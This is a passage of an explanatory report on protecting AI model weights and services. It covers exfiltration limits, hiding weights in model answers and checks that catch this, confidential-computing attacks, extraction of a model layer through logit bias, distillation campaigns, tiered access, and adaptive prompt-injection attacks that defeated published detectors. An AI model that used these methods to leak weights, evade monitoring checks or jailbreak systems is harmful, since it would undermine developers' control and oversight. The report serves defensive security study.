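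Theft is also permanent. A company that discovers a jailbreak can retrain its classifiers, but it can't recall a stolen file.

The argument for securing weights applies to companies that keep them secret. A developer that publishes its weights has given up control of them, and a firm that rents a model through an API never holds them. Both may still care whether the serving machines are secure, because those machines also process customers' prompts.

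### Why a public service exposes its weights

A company could protect an unused model fairly well by encrypting the weights and keeping the key offline, but it can't do this while serving the model. To generate each token, the accelerators (the specialised chips that run models, usually GPUs) must multiply activations by the unencrypted weights. Cryptographers have methods for computing on encrypted numbers, but these are far too slow for large models. The weights therefore stay decrypted in accelerator memory for as long as the service runs.

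A popular service runs many copies of its model, often in data centres that belong to other companies. A model with one trillion parameters of one byte each occupies a terabyte, so each copy needs at least six accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Each copy also needs software to load it, staff to maintain it and a network connection to receive strangers' prompts and send back answers.

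Some critics worry most about the companies that own the data centres. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* points out that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, commits the company to strong protection against corporate espionage teams. The critic doubts that Anthropic could stop such a team if it worked for a cloud company that hosts the weights. The policy requires Anthropic to document how models in a partner's data centre meet its standard, but outsiders can't check those arrangements.

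### Reducing the ways in

The RAND report identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The first remedy is to keep fewer copies of the weights and let fewer programs read them. An engineer fixing a slow service needs to send it prompts and read its error logs, but rarely needs to open the weight files. If the only interface accepts a prompt and returns text, the company running the model can concentrate on hardening that one program by removing unnecessary functions, checking every input and recording every use.

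In February 2026 Anthropic listed ten controls on access to its weights. A thief who tricks an engineer into revealing a password also needs the engineer's hardware security key, which won't work on a fake login page. Only laptops that Anthropic has approved can log in to systems containing weights, and those laptops run only software on an approved list, which makes it hard to plant malware on them. If the thief steals a valid login token instead, sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, and privileged sessions expire after an hour. A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights. If the thief still gains access, other controls block writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter, and a cap on outgoing traffic slows copying by any other route.

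These controls depend on the approver reading the request and on the two employees not working together. An approved program may also contain a flaw that an attacker can exploit.

Encrypting stored files, known as encryption at rest, protects them if a disk or backup is stolen, but it doesn't protect a running server, which holds the decrypted weights in memory. Companies that share machines between customers also need to isolate each customer's processes, storage and temporary files. This matters most when customers can upload code or retrained versions of a model, since a malicious upload could otherwise reach other customers' data or the underlying weights.

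### How long a theft would take

An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. It takes advantage of the size of the weights, because customers' answers are tiny by comparison. If a model has *N* parameters stored in *b* bits each, and data can leave at *R* bits per second, copying it takes

*T* = *N* × *b* / *R*.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Copying it out would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, a speed available to many homes. At 1 megabit per second it would take about 93 days, which gives the company's staff much longer to notice.

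A thief can shorten this by compressing the weights first, usually by storing each one in fewer bits.

| Copy stolen | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits each | 8 trillion bits | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| 1 trillion parameters, 4 bits each | 4 trillion bits | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| 1 trillion parameters, 2 bits each | 2 trillion bits | 33 minutes | 23 days |
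| 30 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 120 billion bits | 2 minutes | 33 hours |

Models usually work nearly as well at 4 bits as at 8. Quality drops more at 2 bits, though a thief with enough computing power could recover some of it by retraining. The same cap gives small models little protection. It must also apply to the total across all routes, since a thief who finds ten exits could otherwise split the data among them and stay under the limit at each. The cap covers only networks, so a thief could still carry the weights out on a storage device, and a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte.

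Anthropic called its egress controls "preliminary" in 2025. It expected its limits on outbound data to become low enough, over time, that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before being detected, even after breaking into much of its network. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable state attackers, goes further. It requires a physical limit on the connection itself, which an intruder could not lift by taking over the software. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives, and the standard acknowledges that this may rule out training a model across several distant sites.

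### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A company can't set the cap below the traffic its customers need. Suppose a cluster generates 10 billion tokens a day, at about 32 bits of text each. That is 320 billion bits a day, or 3.7 megabits per second, which is enough to send 8 trillion bits in 25 days. An intruder who controlled the server could try to hide pieces of the weights in the answers, for example by choosing between equally natural words according to the next bit of the stolen file. An accomplice posing as a customer would collect the answers and decode them.

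*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes having a separate server check the answers. A model normally uses a random number generator to pick its words. If the checking server has the generator's starting value, or seed, it can recompute which words an honest server would have picked. Rounding differences between chips cause slight variation, but anything beyond that is suspicious. The researchers found that this check limited exfiltration to 0.5% or less, with few false alarms. If the intruder could otherwise have used all of the cluster's traffic, the theft would take at least 200 times as long, or nearly 14 years instead of 25 days. The company could also withhold any answer that fails the check and generate a new one. The researchers caution that checking detects hidden messages but doesn't prevent theft by other routes.

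Checking millions of answers creates a statistical problem, because even a rare false alarm will eventually occur. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) deals with this by keeping a running score, *E*, called an e-process. It starts at 1 and rises as evidence of tampering accumulates. If the server is honest, the score's expected value never exceeds 1, and it follows that

P(*E* ever reaches 1/*α*) ≤ *α*.

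With *α* = 0.001, the operator raises the alarm when the score reaches 1,000. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 0.1%, however long the service runs and however often anyone checks the score.

In tests on four models, the method quickly caught every simulated attacker who did not know the seed. Some who knew it and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token were still undetected after 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, stealing 8 trillion bits would take about 270 trillion tokens, or 73 years of the example cluster's output. A 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers. The researchers conclude that checking can slow the theft of the weights but can't stop small secrets from leaking. Such leaks also weaken encryption at rest, because a thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key.

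### Confidential computing, step by step

Even with all these measures, the decrypted weights remain in memory, where the machines' administrators or the cloud company that owns the machines could read them. Confidential computing uses processor features to block this access. It can also protect customers' prompts from the company serving the model.

1. The processor creates a protected area of memory and encrypts everything in it with a key that never leaves the chip. The machine's operating system and administrators can't read the contents. An accelerator with similar features joins through an encrypted connection.
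2. As the software loads, the hardware computes a measurement, *m*, which is a short fingerprint of the code. Changing even one character of the code produces a different fingerprint.
3. The protected software generates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one. The hardware signs a report containing *m*, the public key and a random number supplied by whoever is asking. The signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. This step is attestation.
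4. A key server run by the model's owner checks that the signature is genuine, that the random number is the one it just sent, and that *m* is on its list of approved software. Only then does it release the key to the weights, encrypted so that only this machine can read it.
5. The machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory.
6. The user's device checks a report in the same way, then encrypts the prompt with the machine's public key. The machine decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer before sending it back.

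The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old report made by a machine that was uncompromised at the time. Putting the public key inside the signed report stops an impostor from using another machine's report to obtain the secrets.

The scheme replaces trust in administrators with trust in the chip's maker, the approved software and whoever maintains the list. It also relies on the building's physical security, because most manufacturers do not promise protection against someone who can open the machine. *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester and colleagues, 2025) showed that a device costing about $50, placed between the processor and its memory, could defeat Intel's and AMD's protections. *TEE.fail* (Chuang and colleagues, 2025) extended such attacks to newer memory with equipment costing under $1,000, and recovered the secret keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with such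 a key can make an unprotected machine pass the check in step 4, so the key server will send it the weights. The attack also undermined attestation for Nvidia's accelerators.

These attacks require physical access, so a thief could not carry them out over the internet. But a dishonest employee of a cloud company could use them, and confidential computing is supposed to protect against such employees. Owners can reduce the risk by guarding and inspecting machines and by releasing keys only to machines whose location they have confirmed.

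Thiergart and colleagues also find that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depends on the protected environment of the ordinary processor beside them, so breaking that environment can expose the accelerator too. Current chips can't stop an attacker from combining several individually authorised operations into one that leaks data. They urge AI companies to negotiate with chip makers now, because new hardware security features take years to develop.

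### Apple's design and those of AI developers

Apple built its Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, to protect users' data more than its model. When a request is too demanding for an iPhone, the phone sends it to a server with Apple's own chips. The phone encrypts the request only for servers whose software measurement appears in a public log, which nobody can alter without leaving evidence. Apple publishes this software so that outside researchers can inspect it. The servers keep no user data after answering and have no remote login that staff could use to look at a request. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, which makes it harder to direct one person's requests to a compromised server.

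Ordinary attestation shows which software a machine is running, but a user has no way to judge whether that software is trustworthy. With the log, Apple publishes the software so that experts can check it on everyone's behalf. Users still have to trust Apple's chips, and few AI developers share Apple's advantage of controlling the whole system from phone to server.

In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI called for accelerators that would keep weights encrypted until an authorised chip loaded them. The hardware was still immature, so OpenAI presented this as a direction for research and industry. In 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, published a design that keeps prompts encrypted until they reach a small trusted program close to the accelerator. The same approach can protect the weights. Keeping the trusted program small matters because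 any flaw in it would expose everything it decrypts.

### Flaws in the software that serves models

A machine can pass attestation while running approved software with a serious bug. Most companies that run open models use one of a few programs, called inference servers, which receive requests, group them and pass them to the accelerators. The developers of these servers have concentrated on speed, and researchers have found several kinds of flaw in them.

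One risk is unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds data received over a network using a format that can also carry executable code. In 2025 Oligo Security reported that developers had copied the same unsafe pattern between several projects, including Meta's Llama Stack, vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. An attacker who could reach the affected internal connection could take control of the server and the weights in its memory. Meta fixed its version by switching to a format that carries only data. Operators should also install updates, require authentication on internal connections and keep them off the public internet.

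Another kind is poor checking of memory that several processes share. The security company Wiz found such flaws in Nvidia's Triton server, where an overly detailed error message made the problem worse. Together, the flaws could have let an outsider take control of the server. Nvidia fixed them in August 2025. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, had a path traversal flaw that let a request write a file outside its intended folder. Its developers fixed it in 2024 by validating file names. None of these attacks requires a prompt that a detector would recognise as malicious, because the target is the program that handles the prompt.

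Shared caches can also expose customers' data without any break-in. When a new prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, a server can reuse the cached computation and answer sooner. If all customers share one cache, an unusually fast reply can reveal that somebody else recently sent the same text. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found caches shared between users at seven providers, including OpenAI. Operators can prevent this leak by giving each customer or organisation a separate cache, which vLLM now lets them do by adding a secret value to the cache's labels. They lose some speed where customers' prompts overlap.

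Someone watching the network can also learn about a conversation from the size and timing of its encrypted messages. Most chat services send an answer a few words at a time, which produces a distinctive pattern. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers trained classifiers to recognise from this pattern whether a conversation concerned a chosen sensitive topic, and the classifiers succeeded against most of the models tested. OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random amounts of padding to each message. Providers can also send words in larger batches, though the text then appears less smoothly. Confidential computing doesn't hide these patterns, because they are visible outside the encrypted memory.

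### Which attackers the defences are meant to stop

RAND defined five security levels, each named for the strongest class of attacker that a company at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
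| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Leading developers are still around the middle of this scale. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, cites a *Financial Times* report of 4 December in which two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places both below level 3. All three accounts rely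 on the same report and its unnamed sources, but the rating agrees with an earlier estimate in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker thought that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3.

Anthropic's own description is similar, though it doesn't give itself a RAND level. Its *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on weight security. According to a commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company aims to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It doesn't aim to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who combine previously unknown software flaws, and it believes no other leading developer can stop them either. In February Anthropic had defined sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access,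 so the standard doesn't cover many of the people best placed to steal the weights.

The August appendix lists ten controls, much like February's, but Anthropic removed its caveats on six of them from the public version without identifying which six. Publishing the caveats could help attackers, but without them outside readers can't tell how completely any one control works.

Anthropic expects securing the weights to become harder for three reasons. New data centres, some with less mature security, give attackers more targets. Better models help attackers faster than companies can improve their defences. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive as companies check customers' identities more strictly and make it harder to copy a model through its answers. On this view, a company that strengthens those protections also has to improve the security of its servers.

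Anthropic recommends that developers reach RAND's security level 4 and guard against every insider up to the chief executive, a higher standard than Anthropic itself meets. thezvi welcomed the recommendation in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Thiergart and colleagues, whose group consulted security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, want companies to be able by 2028 or 2029 to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to.

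Their design would keep the weights in single-site enclaves that run only tested and signed code, inside a network with no outside connection. A company could use the model for research and internal work, but couldn't offer it to the public. The researchers justify this by predicting that the most advanced models will earn more from automating research inside the company than from serving customers. Any model that the public can query will have weaker isolation, so companies will need to decide which models are too dangerous to serve that way.

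### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies may sign the EU's 2025 code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The code lists measures such as keeping a register of every place where the weights are stored, encrypting the stored weights, restricting who and what can read them, and hardening interfaces, for example by limiting the rate of output. It also calls for confidential computing where possible. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

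The code sets no RAND level and does not require protection against the strongest state attackers. It exempts a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Developers that do not follow their framework face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law lets developers choose their own security measures, so a developer with modest security can comply by describing it accurately.

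The two regimes also differ on what a company must report after a theft. Signatories of the European code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. Under SB 53, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a thief copied a model and used it quietly, the theft might therefore never appear in a Californian incident report.

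## The case for controlling who may query the model and what it returns

Even when the servers are hardened, an attacker can use the service as a paying customer to search for jailbreaks or collect answers to train a rival model. Both usually take a great many queries. Anthropic's red-teamers sent 198,000 queries to its latest classifier system and found one serious jailbreak. The largest campaign to copy Claude that Anthropic has measured involved more than 151 million exchanges. Attackers on this scale also need accounts that nobody can trace to them, and they learn more when the interface returns more than plain text. The provider can use the interface as a defence because it decides who may open an account, how many queries the account may send and how much detail comes back.

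### What the interface can withhold

To choose each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some interfaces return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which developers use to judge how sure the model is. An attacker can use them to tell whether rewording a request has brought the model closer to complying, even if it still refuses, which is much harder to tell from the text of the refusal alone.

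Some interfaces also let developers write the first words of a reply, for example to make the model answer in a fixed format. Models tend to refuse in their opening words, so an attacker who can supply a cooperative opening may avoid the refusal. Removing the option prevents this attack but inconveniences developers who relied on it.

Providers also hide the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because a competitor could train on it. Claude returns a summary and a coded reference, which Anthropic's servers use to look up the full reasoning on the next turn. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and DeepSeek replayed saved references in new sessions and got Claude to write out the reasoning they referred to. Another developer tried over 12,000 techniques, one per request, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign.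 With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the system prompt, tools or messages that come before the reasoning, because attackers often made such edits to expose the reasoning.

### How researchers recovered part of a production model

Small features of an interface can reveal more than their designers expect. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models for under $20, with the company's permission.

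That layer turns the model's internal summary of a prompt *p*, a list of *h* numbers written *g*(*p*), into one score for each token in the vocabulary:

*z* = *W* · *g*(*p*).

*W* is the layer's table of weights, and *h* is the model's width. GPT-4 had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while a model's width is typically a few thousand. Every list of scores is a combination of the same *h* columns of *W*. If an attacker collects more than *h* lists, each extra one is a combination of earlier ones, so the number of independent lists gives the width. Rounding errors make the count slightly inaccurate. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the method gave 2,047.

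The same calculation also recovers the layer itself, *W*, up to multiplication by an *h* × *h* matrix *G* that the attacker can't determine. A standard decomposition of *Q*, the table of collected lists, produces *W* · *G*.

OpenAI's interface didn't return full lists of scores. It gave the log-probabilities of the top five tokens, but it also let users add a bias to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. The researchers added a large bias *B* to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the usual favourite, *R*. If *y* stands for the log-probabilities returned, then for each boosted token *i*

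*z*ᵢ − *z*ᵣ = *y*ᵢ − *y*ᵣ − *B*.

Repeating this across the vocabulary recovered every score relative to *R*.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimated) |

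OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggested refusing queries that both set a token bias and request probabilities, because the combination made the attack about ten times cheaper. Withholding probabilities altogether doesn't stop the attack, because an attacker can adjust the biases until the model outputs a different token and work out the scores from that. Removing the bias option would stop it, but some developers use that option to control the model's output. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would serve some of those developers and still prevent the attack.

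The researchers saw no obvious way to reach a second layer and no immediate practical use for the first. They left open whether such attacks threaten developers more than distillation does. So far, distillation looks much more serious.

### Training a rival on another model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can also distil a developer's model using answers bought through an API, usually in breach of the provider's terms.

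Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges. By September, the company had traced further campaigns to seven developers.

| Developer | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
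| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| SenseTime | None | No count given |

Some of the growth may reflect better detection. The counts also mix different activities. Moonshot secretly sent some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers, saving at least some for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. All the figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter and campaigns for controls on chip exports to China.

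In September, a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) supported the main accusation. It names six firms and says they also targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok. Some of its dates can't be right, because it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, and neither was released until later in 2025.

### Finding a campaign among ordinary prompts

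A typical distillation prompt might ask the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which is a normal request. Anthropic therefore looks for a pattern of tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, sent from hundreds of accounts and all exercising the same narrow skill.

Limits on individual accounts would miss much of this. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* cites a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators in June, which described 28.8 million exchanges from almost 25,000 accounts over about 45 days. That averages 26 exchanges per account per day, which an ordinary office worker could exceed. Moonshot's relay of customer requests averaged fewer than six per account per day.

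Distillers quickly replace accounts that are banned one at a time, so Anthropic prefers to attribute a group of accounts to one organisation and act against them all. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. However, when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool. Anthropic also runs classifiers that look for attempts to extract reasoning.

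The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with business-sized traffic. They also recommend that providers compare records, since distillers spread their work across several companies.

Once a provider suspects distillation, it can block the request, ban the account or return a less useful answer. The agencies suggest subtly altering the answers. This could spoil the attacker's training data, but a customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. The agencies also note that distillers already test answers for such tampering. Anthropic chose a more open method for Fable 5. If its classifier flags distillation, Anthropic has the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead and tells the user.

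The results are mixed. Zhipu gave up trying to distil Fable's hacking skills and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which it considered less well protected. But according to the three agencies, Moonshot extracted significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train its Kimi K3 model.

### Raising the price of another attempt

A rate limit, which caps how many queries an account can make in a given period, mainly delays an attacker. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo took up to 40 million queries. At 1,000 queries a minute per account, one account would need 28 days, but 100 accounts could finish in under seven hours. Carlini and colleagues point out that a limit can stop someone with many fake accounts only if the provider pools all its users' queries, which creates a privacy risk.

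Bans and identity checks affect the cost of those extra accounts. Suppose an attack takes *n* queries, each query has a chance *q* of getting the account banned, and a replacement costs *c*. The attacker can then expect bans to cost

*n* × *q* × *c*.

If an attack takes 200,000 queries, each with a 1% chance of a ban, and replacement accounts cost $2, the attacker spends about $4,000 on accounts, which many could afford. If the provider requires identity documents and a usable false identity costs $100, the total rises to $200,000. If each ban closes ten linked accounts, it reaches $2 million. These prices are invented, and an attacker with a stolen login pays much less, but the example shows why bans, identity checks and account linking work better together.

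Anthropic checks identity selectively. It can ask for proof when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic conceded that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

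### What retention catches, and what it costs customers

A provider has to store queries to connect suspicious ones across days and accounts. Many of Anthropic's business customers had zero-data-retention contracts, under which it stored none of their prompts or answers. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that stolen customer logins are also hard to spot without a record of normal behaviour.

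Anthropic's rule that it would store customer data was a problem for banks, hospitals and law firms. Their prompts may contain privileged legal advice or drug-safety reports that only authorised staff may read, and a firm that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all its customers and change contracts. Anthropic promised not to train on the stored data, to log every time an employee looked at it and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, but many customers still found the rule difficult to accept.

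The compromise is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic put into public testing in November. The software scans records that the customer stores under its own encryption keys and sends any warnings to the customer's staff. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that OpenAI introduced a similar arrangement in August. These systems protect well against a thief who has stolen a firm's login, but less well against misuse by the firm's own managers, who receive the warnings.

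Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the current policy, keeps the 30-day retention minimum as the default for Fable and Mythos 5.2. Eligible businesses can use Fable with zero retention until the new system is ready for them. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask what "zero" covers, because a provider might discard prompts but keep metadata and safety signals.

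### One model, two services

Knowing who sent a prompt also helps when a classifier can't tell from the text whether to allow it. A security engineer testing a company's defences and a criminal attacking them may send the same prompt. Anthropic found a similar problem in biology when a researcher used Claude to catalogue venom toxins. The stated aim was to design painkillers, but the catalogue could also have helped someone design paralysing agents. The classifier let the work through, as intended, because blocking it would have blocked legitimate medicine too. Anthropic later banned the account for evading its regional restrictions. It concluded that it could safely offer help with the most advanced biology only to users it had vetted.

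Tiered access controls both who may query a model and what it returns. In June 2026 Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It suspended both that month and later restored them. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with classifiers that sent questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and was available only to approved organisations. Anthropic didn't have to train a separate, less capable model for the public, and it can change a customer's access without retraining anything.

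Anthropic started in April by giving an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to only about 50 partners to search for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that about 150 organisations from over 15 countries would join them.

### Who may use Mythos 5.2

The public version, Fable 5.2, still sends flagged questions to other models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. Security professionals can apply for Mythos 5.2 under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and life scientists have a separate programme.

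| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit for organisations | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; reviewed with the US government |

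Individuals need a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also supply their legal name, address and registration number. The two higher tiers require background checks, organisation-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. From 15 December, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant logins and no longer allow long-lived API keys, which thieves can reuse.

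Approval covers security work on an organisation's own systems, and the organisation must apply again to serve clients. Every tier forbids some activities, including extortion and mass destruction of data. Members must accept data retention unless they have an exemption.

OpenAI runs a comparable programme called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is open to individuals and reduces refusals of defensive work on some models. Daybreak Red is open only to organisations and adds more powerful models, though GPT-6 Cyber needs further approval. Members may not resell access, and a large contract doesn't guarantee admission. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* sets similar conditions for scientists, who must show a research purpose that fits their institution's mission.

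In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's broad access with Anthropic's restrictive approach. The positions have since partly reversed for people working alone. An individual can apply for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, but not for the tier that reduces refusals on OpenAI's counterpart, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Who is shut out, and who gets in anyway

These rules favour established firms in friendly countries. A small testing company without recognised credentials needs a year-old business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work before it can apply for Red Team Access, so a new company can't qualify that way. An October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists further grounds for refusal, including the applicant's legal environment and the risk that a government could compel access. Anthropic may turn down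 a careful researcher because of where they work, and it doesn't sell Claude in China. Opening Defense Access to individuals answers part of this objection, but the US government still helps decide who gets the highest tier.

Determined attackers can fake an identity or use someone else's. Proxy services create accounts with false names and stolen cards, then resell access to anyone. In one case, criminals stole a firm's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Distillers can also avoid opening accounts by buying conversations that other people have had with Claude. SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors, which had collected them through intermediaries. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this much harder to stop than direct attacks. One reason is that the original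 user may have been genuine.

No provider can impose these controls on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If a freely available model can do what Mythos does, an attacker has no reason to apply for Mythos. Tiered access can therefore only give defenders a head start, which is how Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) presents it. Just Security puts the average lag of Chinese models, which include the strongest open-weight ones, at about seven months since 2023. It also cites a Brookings Institution suggestion that distillation partly explains how Chinese developers stay so close with far less computing power. If so, providers could lengthen the head start by making distillation harder.

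## Do detectors hold up against attackers who adapt?

Bans and identity checks protect a service only if attackers need many tries to get past its defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, found that attackers who adapt often need very few. The researchers attacked 12 published defences. The developers of most of these had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the researchers achieved a success rate above 90% against most of the 12.

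### Four kinds of attacker

Four of the defences were detectors: Protect AI's encoder, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, Google's Model Armor, and PIGuard, another small encoder. Two more, DataSentinel and MELON, checked whether a text had hijacked a model. The other six changed the prompt or retrained the main model.

Every attacker repeatedly proposed texts, scored the results and revised the most promising attempts. The attackers differed in how they revised their texts and in what they could see.

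| Attacker | How it revised its texts | What it could see |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Calculated which tokens to change | The model's internal calculations |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model proposed texts, and training made it likelier to repeat what had worked | The system's output, a score, and the published description of the defence |
| Search | A language model rewrote the best earlier attempts | The agent's output, and the detector's verdict and confidence score |
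| Human | More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes | The agent's reasoning and tool calls, but not whether a defence was running |

The researchers used the gradient attacker on only one defence because gradient attacks are still unreliable on text. They used reinforcement learning against DataSentinel, and search and human attackers against the four detectors and MELON.

The search had up to 800 tries at each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and a scenario counted as broken if any try achieved the attacker's goal. The table compares the search with AgentDojo's standard attack, which uses the same text every time.

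| Defence | Standard attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median tries needed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

Prompt Guard 2 and Model Armor barely reduced the success of the standard attack on Gemini, so they were weak in this setting even before attackers adapted. PIGuard and MELON are better evidence of what adaptation does, because they stopped every standard attack but failed against adapted attacks in most scenarios. PIGuard also reduced the share of tasks the Gemini agent completed with no attack under way, from 74% to 39%.

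Without any detector, GPT-5 Mini resisted every standard attack, but the search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios. A developer who had run only the standard attacks would have concluded that the model was safe.

Knowing how a defence works also helps an attacker. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search broke MELON in 76% of scenarios when the attacker knew nothing about its design, and in 95% when the attacker knew the design. The reinforcement-learning attacker got past DataSentinel in every case on two similar text-classification tasks. DataSentinel's developers already knew that it was weak on this combination.

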